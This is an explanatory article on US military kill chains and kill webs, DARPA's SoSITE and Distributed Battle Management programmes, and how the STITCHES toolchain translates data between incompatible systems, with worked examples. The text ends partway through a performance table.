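# Software that assembles kill webs: automatic interoperability, target pairing and AI battle management

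## Kill chains, kill webs and the idea of assembling a force by software

A kill chain is the series of steps by which a military finds a target, attacks it and checks the result. The US Air Force counts six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The list grew out of a speech in October 1996, when General Ronald Fogleman, then the service's chief of staff, predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" came later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

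Every step needs equipment, such as a radar, a radio, a command post or a gun. For most of the history of guided weapons, engineers decided years before a war which of these would work together. Since about 2014 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky long-range research for the Pentagon, has paid for software that would let commanders combine them during the fight. The Air Force and then the whole Pentagon followed.

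### One kill chain, step by step

On 3 September 2020, an Army howitzer shot down a drone over White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The drone was standing in for a cruise missile, and Air Force staff at Joint Base Andrews in Maryland gave the order to fire. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Smart’ Bullet Downs Cruise Missile in 2nd ABMS Test* (2020) reports that Air Force bombers playing the enemy launched six target drones, a mixture of old and new sensors tracked them, and the data went to a command centre at Andrews.

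Heather Penney's paper for the Mitchell Institute (2023), an air-power think tank, explains what each step requires. To find a target, a sensor has to detect it, and sensors suit some targets and conditions better than others. An infrared tracker that picks out a hot engine against cold sky may detect nothing through thick cloud. White Sands had radars, infrared imagers and sensor towers. To fix the target, operators establish what it is, whose it is, and where it is, precisely enough to shoot. Recognizing an aircraft as a Russian-designed Su-27 fighter doesn't show whose it is, since both allies and adversaries of the United States fly it. Tracking keeps the target's identity linked to its position as it moves. If the radar loses the object even for a moment, someone has to identify it again, which returns the chain to the fix step.

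Targeting means choosing a weapon based on what is in range, how long the target will stay exposed, and what else the weapon might hit. At White Sands the candidates included the howitzer, a naval gun on a test stand, an F-16 fighter, an MQ-9 drone and a ground launcher. Engaging means firing the weapon and then guiding it. Some missiles need updated target positions by radio until their own radar can detect the target. The last step is to assess whether the shot worked and whether to fire again.

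The event was a test of how data moved, though the guided shell drew most of the attention. Officials at US Northern Command, which defends North America, told the magazine that a radar operator who saw something would normally pick up the phone, while others typed what they knew into a chat service. All the information came together only in the mind of a colonel, who after about 12 minutes had to decide whether the country was under threat. A cruise missile flying at 800 kilometres an hour covers 160 kilometres in 12 minutes.

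Some 60 companies took part in the staged demonstration, and their programmers repaired code on the spot. In a rehearsal two days earlier, some data feeds ran up to five minutes late, and data links in remote areas failed. The War Zone's *MQ-9 Reaper, Howitzer, Rocket Toting F-16 All Shoot Down Mock Cruise Missiles* (2020) reports that the drone and the F-16 also each destroyed a target, and that all these defences were still experimental. The test showed that a chain across two services could work on a prepared range, but it is poor evidence of how one would perform against an enemy jamming the radios.

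### Why the links were fixed in advance

Chains arranged beforehand can be quick. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) describes a strike in Baghdad on 7 April 2003 that followed a reported sighting of Saddam Hussein at about 2 p.m. A B-1 bomber was re-routed at 2:48 and had bombed the site by 3. Penney records that the Air Force later linked radar aircraft directly to F-16s, which cut the time from first detection to strike to under ten minutes. These chains worked because their parts were already compatible and because the enemies of those years could do little to interfere.

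The fit came partly from physics and partly from procurement. Planners work backwards from the target, and a chain meant for a concrete aircraft shelter is no use against a manoeuvring fighter. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, found that the Pentagon had long put each weapon system's performance ahead of its ability to connect with others. Each system arrived with its own data formats, so joining two of them was an engineering project. In Magnuson's *DARPA Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare* (2018), Dan Patt, a former deputy director at DARPA, said that the linked sensors and missiles of the late Cold War took years of such work and remained "very brittle". Even the Air Force's two most advanced fighters, the F-22 and the F-35A, could not share data with each other without giving up some of their stealth.

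The usual remedy is a data link, a radio network with an agreed catalogue of messages. Link 16 is the main one in the US and NATO forces. BAE Systems, a manufacturer, describes it as a standardised system for exchanging tactical data in real time, in which participants share the channel by transmitting in their own time slots. According to Armada International, planners group participants by function and assign slots accordingly, so fighters get slots for weapons-control messages and a tanker, which doesn't need them, does not. This is efficient as long as planners know beforehand who will need to talk to whom. Aircraft without Link 16 equipment cannot take part. In May 2026, *Air Force, Force Structure and Modernization Programs* (Tabor, Cropsey and Niemi, 2026) asked Congress for $105 million to buy Link 16, satellite links, a common electronics interface and spares for the MQ-9, a drone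 that had been in service for nearly two decades.

A fixed arrangement also gives an enemy clear targets. Penney describes a doctrine of "system destruction", under which China would attack the connections and the few aircraft that serve many chains at once. Jamming Link 16 could break many chains without destroying any weapons.

### From chain to web

A kill web is a pool of sensors, command nodes and weapons from which commanders can form many different kill chains, and form others when something breaks. Suppose a force has 20 sensors, 5 command nodes and 30 weapons, and any sensor can report to any node and any node can direct any weapon. There are then 20 × 5 × 30 = 3,000 possible chains for a single target. If each weapon instead had one sensor and one command node assigned to it, there would be 30.

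The web needs 100 links between sensors and command nodes and 150 between nodes and weapons, and these 250 links make 3,000 chains possible. It also degrades gradually, though unevenly. Losing one sensor removes 150 chains, a twentieth of the total, while losing one command node removes 600, a fifth, so this imaginary force is most vulnerable at its command nodes. Patt was making the same kind of calculation when he told Magnuson that separating the functions of sensing, deciding and acting would create "thousands upon thousands of connections".

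But 3,000 is an upper limit because, as Penney insists, the parts of a web are not interchangeable. For example, a fighter's air-to-air radar is the wrong sensor for a target on the ground, and a link may be too slow for the weapon that depends on it. If only 4 of the sensors can see the target and only 6 of the weapons can reach it, 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 chains remain. With a second target in the air, some of those chains compete for the same launcher. Even 120 chains are far more than a person can compare in the minute or two available.

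Penney favours kill webs in the long run but doubts that they are ready to be relied on in a war, because their networks are open to attack and they are hard to manage at the pace of a fight with China. Penney therefore argues for more F-35s and B-21 bombers in the meantime, since one aircraft that carries its own sensors and weapons can complete a kill chain without a network. The argument has force because a web is useful only while enough of its links survive, but the aircraft that can work without those links are also the expensive ones whose loss would hurt a force most.

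Cross-service kill chains have become more routine since 2020. In an exercise at Fort Carson, Colorado, in March 2026, an Army special forces group sent target data from a commercial network, across classification levels and through an Army division's systems, to a Marine Corps weapon. People supervised and intervened, but entered less data by hand than usual. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Closing the Sensor-to-Shooter Gap, One Dynamis Serial at a Time* (2026) reports that shared flight-path data cut the time needed to clear airspace for rockets by up to 80 per cent, but does not give the actual times.

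### Mosaic warfare

DARPA had by then been promoting a broader version of the idea for almost a decade. In August 2017 its Strategic Technology Office, led by Tom Burns with Patt as his deputy, presented what the two called mosaic warfare, which meant fighting with many simpler units, combined as needed, instead of a few multi-purpose platforms. According to DARPA's *Strategic Technology Office Outlines Vision for “Mosaic Warfare”* (2017), the United States was losing its advantage because other countries could increasingly buy technology comparable to American satellites, stealth aircraft and precision weapons, while new American systems took so long to develop that their electronics could be obsolete on delivery. A force built from cheaper units that could be combined in this way would be able to lose some of them and keep fighting.

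Burns compared existing weapons to jigsaw pieces, each cut to fit one place in one picture, unlike tiles, which can go anywhere. In one example Burns gave Magnuson, a robot travelling ahead of a ground force spots a tank and sends its coordinates to a launcher in the rear, which fires. Burns conceded that this sounded easy, but the Army could not do it in 2018 because it had no such vehicles to send forward and the interfaces could not carry that kind of information. In another example, four F-16s fly behind four inexpensive drones to meet four enemy fighters. Each drone carries a different sensor or weapon, so the opponent has many more possibilities to consider.

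It is unclear whether an opponent would in fact be overwhelmed, because the 2017 announcement relies on an analogy and reports no trial. Complexity also burdens the side that creates it, which has to keep track of all the tiles.

Mosaic warfare was also never a single programme that could be tested. Haystead's *DARPA STO Talks "Architecture on Demand"* reports a talk in which Tim Grayson, who succeeded Burns, described it as a portfolio, "a federation of programs", each of which had to be useful by itself. The 2017 list included SoSITE, for integrating separate systems, along with programmes for designing combinations of forces, managing battles and keeping communications working under attack. The programmes shared a view about when to choose a force package. Grayson wanted to delay that choice until "as close as possible to time of need", as Breaking Defense quotes him, and to leave it to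 the people doing the fighting.

### Connecting systems and choosing among them

That ambition gives software two tasks, which are to make systems able to exchange data and to decide which of them to use. DARPA's *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020) describes the September 2020 demonstration, which included a DARPA product for each task. STITCHES generated middleware, software that converts one program's output into a form another can read. ACK compared possible combinations of assets and recommended one to the commander.

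The two tasks go wrong in different ways. A faulty conversion sends the wrong coordinates to the right gun, whereas a poor choice can use up a missile that the ship should have saved for something else, even if the coordinates are perfect. Engineers can check a conversion against a correct answer, but the quality of a choice depends on what the commander values and what the ship's own commander had planned for that missile. If a force solves only the first problem, its staff must choose among 3,000 options without help. If it solves only the second, it gets excellent recommendations, but someone still has to read them out over the telephone.

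Two official efforts cover both tasks. GAO defines command and control as a commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces. Battle management is the part of command and control that directs what each unit does during the fight, when, and with what support. The Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS) is the Air Force's effort to link sensors, commanders and weapons for battle management. The U.S. Air Force's *Advanced Battle Management System* contrasts it with the E-8, a radar aircraft that carried its battle managers on board. ABMS spreads their work across a network of dispersed sites and supplies those sites with software, data infrastructure and portable command posts.

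Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the Pentagon-wide effort to which ABMS, the Army's Project Convergence and the Navy's Project Overmatch contribute. It dates from 2019 and is a concept for guiding investment, not a single system to buy. Its first slogan was about connecting every sensor to every shooter, which a senior Air Force official told GAO people now largely regard as unrealistic and unhelpful. GAO itself criticized the Pentagon for having no way to tell which projects served the concept or how far they had progressed, and in mid-2026 it still listed all three of its recommendations as open.

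Funding has come faster than the framework. Stephen Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, called AI-enabled decision-making the cornerstone of CJADC2 in a memorandum of 9 March 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). He also gave permanent status to the Maven Smart System, Palantir's data and targeting platform. The budget line that pays for Maven was about $240 million in fiscal 2026. The Pentagon asked for more than $2 billion for fiscal 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027 to move beyond ‘fragmented’* (2026).

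### Five functions that software might take over

"AI battle management" can mean anything from converting a message to ordering a strike. Five functions cover the range:

- Connect: make the data from one system usable by another.
- Pair: match a sensor and a weapon to a target.
- Plan: arrange pairings, movements and support in time, so that they form a course of action, a proposal for which forces do what and in what order.
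- Choose: select one course of action from those on offer.
- Authorise: give the order to carry it out, with the legal and military authority to do so.

Connecting is the first of the two software tasks. The second is divided into pairing, planning and choosing, because a program may do one of them well and another badly. Authorising depends on who holds responsibility, and better software does not settle that. At White Sands in 2020, software brought the data together, AI tools suggested courses of action, and Air Force staff gave the order to fire. The AI tools still needed work.

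Official requirements already include functions well down the list. A Pentagon document of October 2024, summarised by GAO, sets out 12 functions that CJADC2 systems should perform, including generating courses of action, selecting the optimal ones, and managing authorities such as the rules of engagement. The wording does not specify how much of the selecting a person does. A former senior defence official raised the same uncertainty about Maven with DefenseScoop in 2026. The official distinguished software that comes up with targets for people to review from software that the military does its targeting from, and called the second "a big deal".

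## DARPA's first programmes for composed air forces

In 2014 DARPA started two programmes that worked on different parts of assembling an air force during a fight. System of Systems Integration Technology and Experimentation (SoSITE) sought ways to make separately built aircraft, sensors and weapons work together. Distributed Battle Management (DBM) sought software to help pilots and airborne controllers direct these systems, even when their radios were jammed.

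Nils Sandell, then head of DARPA's Strategic Technology Office, explained how SoSITE and DBM fitted together in an interview for Pellerin's *DARPA uses open systems to boost airpower*. A few crewed aircraft would fly with simpler uncrewed ones that each did a single job, such as carrying weapons, jammers or sensors. The uncrewed aircraft would enter the most dangerous airspace, and their sensors would let the crewed aircraft stay silent and harder to detect. The pilot would become a battle manager who decides what the other aircraft do, which is too much work for someone also flying a jet. SoSITE was to supply the mixed force, and DBM the automation that would help the pilot manage it.

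Other DARPA programmes addressed related problems. According to *DARPA S&T Program* (Urban, 2016), RSPACE was to help an air operations centre select aircraft and payloads for the day's missions, while CODE dealt with cooperation within a team of drones. DBM covered the air battle itself in real time.

### The argument from cost and obsolescence

John Shaw, SoSITE's programme manager, set out the case for mixed forces in a briefing, *System of System Integration Technology and Experimentation (SoSITE)* (2016). A crewed aircraft has to come back, so its designers put survivability first and lethality second. Shaw called survivability the main driver of crewed combat aircraft costs, and argued that it also stops the services from upgrading these aircraft as fast as technology moves. For an "attritable" drone, one cheap enough that a commander can accept losing some, lethality comes first and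 survivability second. For an expendable drone, low cost replaces survivability as the second priority.

Shaw's other premise was that developing a weapon system usually takes longer than developing a countermeasure to it, and that opponents respond faster as a campaign goes on. The examples were night bombing in the Second World War and Rolling Thunder, the American bombing of North Vietnam in the 1960s. As a hypothetical illustration, if a fighter takes fifteen years to develop and opponents need three to develop a countermeasure, they will have that countermeasure for most of the fighter's service life. Shaw concluded that a mixture of expensive and cheap aircraft would resist obsolescence better than expensive aircraft alone, and that well-chosen combinations of good systems might come close to the best.

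The premises support buying a mixture, but they do not show that it would win, because an enemy could still jam the links between its parts. Sandell conceded to Pellerin that open designs also give hackers more places to attack. DARPA's contractors were working on defences such as loading software at random places in memory, so that an intruder would not know where to look. Sandell proposed adding to the F-22 and F-35 rather than replacing them, because the services would probably never be able to buy as many as they wanted.

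### Choosing late

Shaw gave two principles for choosing forces late, an approach Grayson would later call for. "Float and flow" means waiting until the need arises to decide which capabilities to use, which systems will provide them and what role each will play. "Compose then optimize" means choosing the systems first, then tuning them and the connections between them. In conventional aircraft design, by contrast, engineers start with requirements, divide them among the parts and fit the parts tightly together.

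Suppose a commander has to hit a mobile missile launcher. Under float and flow, the commander uses whichever drone is nearby to find it and whichever bomber is nearby to attack it, rather than a pair chosen years earlier. Under compose then optimize, software trims the connection between the two aircraft so that it carries only the data the bomber needs, in a form the bomber's computer accepts.

DARPA's *Operating in Contested Environments* (2015) quotes Shaw comparing the idea to a smartphone, whose owner can add an app without buying a new phone. The comparison fits swapping a sensor or a program on one aircraft better than it fits combining several aircraft, where the parts move, lose contact and get shot down.

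A combination of systems that a commander picks shortly before a mission has never been tested as a whole. Lockheed Martin, one of four companies that DARPA hired to design such combinations, proposed to describe every part thoroughly in advance. Taylor (2016) explains the method in *System of Systems Integration Technology & Experimentation (SoSITE)*. Analysts record each system's sensors, warhead, data links, airframe and tactics. Software then generates many configurations of the available systems and discards those whose probability of completing each task, or the whole mission, falls below a set threshold. Human experts evaluate the remaining configurations.

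Suppose the filter rejects any configuration with less than a 0.6 chance of success. A configuration with a 0.9 chance of detecting the target, a 0.8 chance of passing on its position and a 0.7 chance of hitting it with one missile has a 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 chance of success, so it is rejected. Adding a second missile raises the chance of at least one hit to 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 and the chance of success to about 0.66, so the configuration passes. But this assumes that the missiles fail independently. If they always fail together, for example because the same decoys fool both, the second missile adds nothing and the chance of success is still 0.504. The filter's accuracy therefore depends on data about how parts fail together, which is difficult to get by studying each part separately.

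### Flight tests at China Lake

Taylor's briefing included a provisional schedule for experiments at China Lake, a Navy test range in California, from late 2016 to September 2019. They would start with a single air-to-air kill chain, move on to several, add strikes on ground targets and finally combine air-to-air and ground-strike missions. DARPA planned to simulate any equipment that was not ready to fly, according to its annual budget request for networked-warfare projects, *PE 0603766E* (2017).

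In July 2018 Lockheed Martin (2018) announced the results of a series of flights. They linked a ground station, a flying test bed, a C-12 (a small turboprop transport) and a flight test aircraft. DARPA's STITCHES translation software carried data between them. The company listed four achievements:

- The software composed and sent messages between systems automatically, including systems that used older data links.
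- Aircraft exchanged new kinds of information in flight through Link 16.
- Cockpit simulators on the ground exchanged data with live aircraft in real time.
- The F-35's radar, the APG-81, worked with DARPA software that recognises targets automatically, which was meant to reduce the operator's workload.

An open mission computer, which Lockheed calls the Einstein Box, hosted the new software and provided security between the systems. It was meant to let engineers test a capability quickly before installing it on operational aircraft.

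These flights are decent evidence for connecting, the first of the five functions that software might take over. Machines that did not share a format exchanged data in the air over a radio link already in service. The flights are weak evidence for the other four functions. Lockheed's announcement mentions "contested environments" but describes no jamming, opposing force or weapon release. Lockheed said the simulator link demonstrated a shorter path from data to decision, but gave no times or error rates. It also did not say how long the engineers took to join the systems, although the programme had promised rapid integration. The first item on Taylor's schedule was a complete kill chain, which the announcement does not describe.

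### Planning when the radios fail

Aircraft that can exchange data still need a way to divide up tasks. With reliable radios this is fairly simple, since one planner can collect every report, make a single plan and send each aircraft its part. Craig Lawrence, who managed DBM, said in DARPA's launch announcement (2014) that many existing algorithms assumed reliable communications. Under jamming, each aircraft has only the data from its own sensors and what its neighbours sent before the link dropped.

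*DARPA releases solicitation for DBM program to plan air battles* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2014) summarises a scenario from DARPA's solicitation. A Navy E-2D, a radar aircraft that carries battle managers, is working with several F-35s and a drone that has an infrared sensor. Jamming has blinded the surveillance radar and cut the data links and satellite connection. The infrared sensor still works, so the drone finds the target and relays messages. Software on the E-2D combines the data to locate and identify the target, then offers several options ranked by risk and likelihood of success. DARPA wanted the approach to extend from this single target to hundreds or thousands.

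A better-informed aircraft can make the team's result worse. Suppose two fighters, Alpha and Bravo, have one missile each and every shot hits. The agreed plan sends Alpha against a bomber worth 10 points and Bravo against an escort fighter worth 4. Alpha then detects a second bomber, worth 8, that only Alpha can reach. Bravo could attack the first bomber instead of the escort.

| What happens | Alpha destroys | Bravo destroys | Total |
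|---|---|---|---|
| The radio works and both replan | Second bomber (8) | First bomber (10) | 18 |
| The radio fails and both keep to the plan | First bomber (10) | Escort (4) | 14 |
| Alpha replans, but Bravo never hears of it | Second bomber (8) | Escort (4) | 12 |

Alpha can ask Bravo to confirm, but jamming can block the confirmation too. So the software on each aircraft has to estimate what its neighbours know and intend, as well as where the enemy is, and decide what to send over a weak link. In this example, a short message telling Bravo to take the first bomber is worth up to 6 points, while a detailed radar picture could use up the link without changing the outcome.

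DARPA set aside about $10.1 million for the first phase, which covered algorithms and displays. In 2016 Lockheed Martin won a $16.2 million contract to build an integrated prototype (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Lockheed Martin to design full-up prototype decision aids*, 2016). BAE Systems developed two programs that flew in the trials, CONSENSUS and ARMS. According to BAE Systems (2018), CONSENSUS fuses raw data from several aircraft and sensors into one common picture and gives pilots guidance on targeting. ARMS handles planning and control and proposes ways to engage targets in the air and on the ground or to search an area. Together they are supposed to keep the same account of the mission on every aircraft and let aircraft swap roles.

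The software also manages the network. It takes in the positions of friendly forces and the mission plan, and monitors the condition of the links. When capacity is short, it ranks and compresses messages. If two aircraft can't reach each other directly, it looks for a third to relay the message. Jarrod Kallberg, who managed the work at BAE, told C4ISRNET (2018) that the pilot should not have to think about any of this. In its public accounts, BAE does not explain how ARMS would decide when an aircraft should abandon an agreed plan even though its neighbour has gone silent, as in the case of Alpha and Bravo.

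### What the trials of battle management showed

DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory first flew the software in early 2018. Over 11 days they made seven live flights that mixed real and simulated aircraft, and did other runs entirely in simulation. Lawrence told C4ISRNET that the software helped airmen follow the situation and assign tasks across the team, and worked out routes and payload schedules for the uncrewed aircraft.

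BAE Systems' *Distributed Battle Management (DBM) program successfully concludes* (2020) lists three virtual test events and one live flight event at the Air Force Test Pilot School. In the final demonstration, in April 2019, two fighter pilots planned a strike on ground targets with up to 14 uncrewed vehicles while fighting several enemy aircraft that reacted to them. That is up to seven vehicles per pilot, many more than a pilot could route by hand during a fight. BAE does not say how many of the 14 were real. Its accounts give no figures for how much of the communication was cut, how often pilots accepted the software's proposals, or how the same pilots performed without it. The trials therefore show that the software ran on aircraft and that pilots could use it, but not how much it helped.

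The software paired weapons with targets and drew up plans, while people kept the authority to fire. Kallberg said that the software could instruct an uncrewed aircraft when and how to shoot, but that the aircraft would not release a weapon until a person had reviewed the decision. This rule is in tension with the programme's purpose. DBM could make better use of limited communication, but a drone that has lost contact with every human can only keep flying its route and watching its target. It can't attack until a link returns, even if only by relay through another aircraft.

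### What survived

C4ISRNET had reported that planners would decide at the programme's end in July 2019 whether to field DBM. BAE's 2020 account does not mention any service adopting the whole system, but parts of it were reused. SoSITE took up DBM technology, and other military research programmes used the Information Broker, the component that manages what a team shares when bandwidth is scarce. BAE also kept the algorithms for routing aircraft and for matching weapons, sensors and targets, and extended them to new uses. In Munoz's *DARPA battle management programme may play into US Army requirements*, BAE's Chris Eisenbies suggested that the technology could move into the Army's Project Convergence, though he was not announcing a contract.

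SoSITE did less flying as the programme went on. DARPA put its cost at $36.1 million in fiscal 2016, but the budget request *PE 0603766E* (2019) put the figure for fiscal 2020 at $14.0 million. The document attributes the last drop to a shift from flight demonstrations to demonstrations of the toolchain. It still lists plans for live experiments in electronic attack, strikes and the suppression of air defences, but reports no results. DARPA's *SoSITE* page, which now marks the programme as complete, had set a more ambitious goal, which was to make an adversary spend more to counter these combinations than the United States spent to field them. Neither the page nor the budget request includes a measurement of this.

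Two later programmes adopted SoSITE's design principles: PROTEUS, for small units fighting in cities, and SESU, for small units facing much larger forces. SoSITE's most concrete product was STITCHES. By September 2016, according to Shaw, DARPA had delivered a prototype to the Air Force, the Navy and the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre. For fiscal 2020, it planned to put the toolchain in an accredited cloud repository and hand it over to several military services.

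## How STITCHES translates between systems that share no standard

STITCHES generates the code that carries a message between two systems with no format in common. In his 2016 technical briefing *STITCHES*, Evan Fortunato explains the toolchain using a radar, a tracker that joins the radar's detections into tracks, and a display. Separate teams built the three systems, and each system has its own message formats. The radar's messages contain what the tracker needs, but in the wrong form.

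STITCHES depends on the systems' messages having compatible content. *Global interoperability without global consensus, a DARPA solution via the STITCHES toolchain* (Jones, 2019) describes it as converting messages into "semantically equivalent" ones, which hold the same information in a different form. STITCHES can turn miles into kilometres, but it can't supply an altitude that a radar never measured. It also doesn't let one radio receive another's signal. The Mitchell Institute's *Speed Is Life* (2021) lists relaying between incompatible radios and translating data as separate jobs within DARPA's set of integration tools.

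### Messages as nodes, rules as links

The Field and Transform Graph (FTG) is a network of data formats. Each node describes either a field, such as a time or a position, or a whole message, which refers to the nodes of the fields inside it. In the briefing, a sensor's message consists of its source, the time, the area covered, the probability of detection, the number of detections and the detections. A node can hold properties, which are precise mathematical statements about the field. An engineer who knows the system can write all of this without consulting anyone outside the team.

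A link is a rule, which the briefing calls a transform, for converting one field into another. Someone from each side has to agree on what the two fields mean. The engineers write the rule in a small programming language made for the purpose. Nobody else has to approve it, and the rules already in the graph stay as they are.

Shaw illustrated this with positions. Organisation A reports latitude and longitude. Organisation B uses Earth-centred inertial coordinates, which give distances from the planet's centre along axes that don't turn with it. Organisation C uses the military grid. A and B agree on rules for converting between their systems, and so do B and C. Software can then convert A's positions into C's by way of B's, although A and C have never discussed a conversion. A British organisation that uses the British National Grid can exchange positions with all three by agreeing on rules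 only with A.

Connecting formats in a graph can take far fewer rules than converting directly between every pair. For 50 formats, direct conversion takes 50 × 49 = 2,450 rules, counting each direction separately. A graph needs at least 49 agreements, each with one rule for each direction, or 98 rules. A common standard would need about as many, 100, but everyone would have to accept it first.

With the minimum of 98 links, there is only one route between any two formats. Some routes will be long, and a mistake in a rule near the middle of the graph will corrupt every conversion that uses it. Engineers may therefore want more than 98.

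### How a chain fills a gap

Fortunato's worked example uses three clocks that disagree. The sensor's engineers have agreed on rules with the tracker's and with the display's:

- Tracker time = sensor time − 17, and sensor time = tracker time + 17.
- Display time = sensor time − 36, and sensor time = display time + 36.

The tracker now has to send its tracks to the display, but nobody has written a rule that joins their clocks. The software searches the graph and finds a path from tracker time to sensor time to display time. Putting one rule inside the other gives

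display time = (tracker time + 17) − 36 = tracker time − 19.

If the tracker stamps a track with the time 100, the sensor's clock reads 117 and the display's reads 81. The software uses the sensor's definition of time as an intermediate step in the conversion. The track itself doesn't pass through the sensor, so the sensor could be switched off.

STITCHES converts whole messages using the same rules. An engineer lists which field of the source message fills which field of the destination message, and the software finds a conversion for each pair. The display's version of the sensor message has no field for the probability of detection, so the conversion drops it.

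Dropping a value is harmless at the end of a chain, but in the middle it can deprive later systems of data they could use. In another of Fortunato's examples, a new radar adds a high-resolution signature to each detection, which can help identify the target. Its engineers write a rule that translates the new message into the old radar's message, so the new radar can replace the old one anywhere. But the old message has no field for the signature, so systems that receive the data through that message don't get it. To use the signature in a new tracker, the engineers have to add a direct rule between the two new messages. A chain can therefore lose useful data even when every step is correct. The search can't recover that data, so people have to notice when a better rule is worth writing.

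Extra links can also make the graph inconsistent. If an engineer later adds a direct rule that display time equals tracker time minus 20, the graph gives two answers that differ by 1, depending on the route. *Multipath verification of data transforms in a system of systems* (Dutertre, Jha and colleagues, 2025) describes a patented way to find such conflicts, in which a solver checks whether all the routes between two fields give equivalent results.

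### From a list of connections to running code

The toolchain needs two more descriptions before it can build anything. The first lists the messages each system sends and receives, the programming languages and network methods it supports, and its computing resources. The second describes the configuration, which is the set of systems someone wants to join. It names each system and lists the connections between them, including which message goes from which interface to which. The simple example has three connections: radar to tracker, radar to display, and tracker to display.

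From these the software works out a chain of rules for each connection and chooses the layers of code that will carry it. Three of the layers do most of the work:

- The transform layer applies the chain of conversion rules.
- The serialising layer turns the resulting message into a string of bytes. The briefing gives Google's Protocol Buffers, a common packing format, as an example.
- The transport layer sends the bytes to the other system, for instance through ZeroMQ, a messaging library.

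At the far end, matching layers receive the bytes and rebuild the message. An interface connects these layers to the system's own software. The toolchain starts writing this interface, and the system's engineer finishes it once for each version of the system. The interface then works in every configuration, but the toolchain regenerates the other layers for each one.

A compiler turns this description into a program. It first writes the chain in an intermediate language that engineers can read, edit and test, and checks that the data types match. It then rewrites the chain in a form that is easier to optimise. Finally, it generates C++ or Java code and compiles it for the machine.

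Optimisation matters because different people wrote the rules in a chain at different times, so one rule might turn bytes into a number and the next might turn it back. The compiler removes such pairs, along with needless copying and repeated calculations, and can merge several passes through the same list into one. This applies Shaw's "compose then optimize" to a few lines of code. Because the compiler works on one known configuration, it can also leave out information that the destination doesn't use.

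Radar data is the hardest case for this approach. Shaw compared two ways to send a time, a latitude and a longitude. A self-describing message includes the name and size of each field, which makes it easy to extend but long. A packed message puts the same three values into 160 bits in a fixed order, and compression can shrink it further. Systems that send a lot of data quickly tend to use packed messages, but engineers find writing conversion rules for them painful.

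STITCHES adds an unpacked version of each packed message to the graph, with the same content laid out field by field. Engineers write rules for converting between the two versions, and other systems link to the unpacked one. Converting between two packed formats then takes three steps: unpacking the message, converting it to the other system's unpacked format, and packing the result. Running these steps separately would waste a lot of time, so the compiler has to turn them into something as fast as a direct conversion.

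### Old systems that nobody can change

This method requires each system to run the code that STITCHES generates, which many older weapons can't do. They may lack spare computing capacity, or their owners may not have permission to alter certified software. For these systems, the engineer writes an interface that uses the system's existing protocol, and the generated code runs on a separate computer that Fortunato calls an open compute environment. Lockheed Martin's Einstein Box was a computer of this general kind.

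DARPA (2020) said the toolchain makes connections without hardware upgrades or changes to a system's existing software. That is fair for the old system, but the combination still needs a computer somewhere, and on an aircraft that computer needs space, power and cooling. The old system also keeps its limits. For example, if its protocol sends a position every ten seconds, no conversion will produce one every second.

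The separate computer also adds a hop, so data has to be packed, sent and unpacked one more time. Running the old system's interface on the computer at the other end of the connection would remove the hop. Fortunato avoided this because the 2016 design relied on each interface existing in only one place, and some configurations with backups need the interface's data in several places.

### Messages that have to be combined

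The clock rules need no memory because each incoming message produces one outgoing message. Other conversions have to wait for several messages, and STITCHES handles these with what the briefing calls synchronising transforms.

In one case, a camera produces images without a reliable time, and a GPS receiver supplies the time separately. The transform takes the images in order of arrival and attaches the latest GPS time it has received to each one. This is simple and never delays an image, but the time can be out of date. If the receiver sends one message a second, an image's time may be almost a second old, long enough for a target moving at 200 metres a second to travel almost 200 metres.

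In the other case, the sender splits one report into pieces. A NATO format for radar data sends each dwell, the radar's look at one area, as a header, a series of data messages and a trailer. The tracker accepts only a complete dwell in a single message. The transform therefore works in three stages:

1. When the header arrives, it opens a new message and fills in the source, time, area covered and probability of detection.
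2. As each data message arrives, it adds the detections to a list. In the briefing's example there are up to 32 data messages with up to 16 detections each, so the list holds up to 32 × 16 = 512.
3. When the trailer arrives, it counts the detections, completes the message and sends it.

The three short blocks of rules replace code that a programmer would otherwise write for this pair of systems. This conversion is more fragile than the clock conversion, because losing one piece invalidates the entire dwell. If a poor link dropped 1 message in 100 and the losses were independent, only about 71 per cent (0.99³⁴) of dwells sent in 34 pieces would arrive complete.

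### Checks that stop a message

An execution monitor is a layer that checks messages while the system runs. Engineers write the checks as properties of the graph's nodes, and the toolchain loads as many of them into each configuration's monitors as computing resources allow. The monitor suppresses any message that fails a check. The toolchain can also add an authentication code, a cryptographic signature that lets the receiver detect forgery or tampering.

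The monitors help defend against hackers. Each configuration also gets only the interfaces it needs. The generated code can differ between configurations, which makes it harder for an attacker to reuse a method that worked before.

Such checks can catch impossible values but miss wrong values that are plausible. Suppose a faulty rule swaps latitude and longitude, and the monitor requires every latitude to be between −90 and 90. White Sands is at about 33 degrees north and 106 degrees west, so the swapped latitude would be −106, and the monitor would stop the message. Baghdad is at about 33 degrees north and 44 degrees east. Swapping its coordinates gives a valid position in the Black Sea off Crimea, so the message would go through. A tighter check could require positions to be within the area of operations, but someone would have to think of it and keep it up to date.

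Suppression can also block genuine messages. If an engineer set a rule too strictly, the only report of an approaching missile might break it, and the operator would see nothing. Suppression therefore delegates a small but real amount of judgement to the software, which determines during the fight which data people and weapons receive.

### How fast the generated code ran

The performance test in the 2016 briefing addressed the concern that code assembled from general-purpose rules would be too slow for radar data. According to Shaw's companion slides, one radar program sent packed messages to four tracker programs, each of which needed a different amount of conversion. For each tracker, the engineers compared the optimised three-step chain through the unpacked twins with a hand-written direct conversion.

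| Conversion needed | C++, chain | C++, by hand | Java, chain | Java, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,889 Mbit/s, 0.7 ms | 2,897 Mbit/s, 0.7 ms | 3,000 Mbit/s, 1.1 ms | 3,005 Mbit/s, 1.0 ms |
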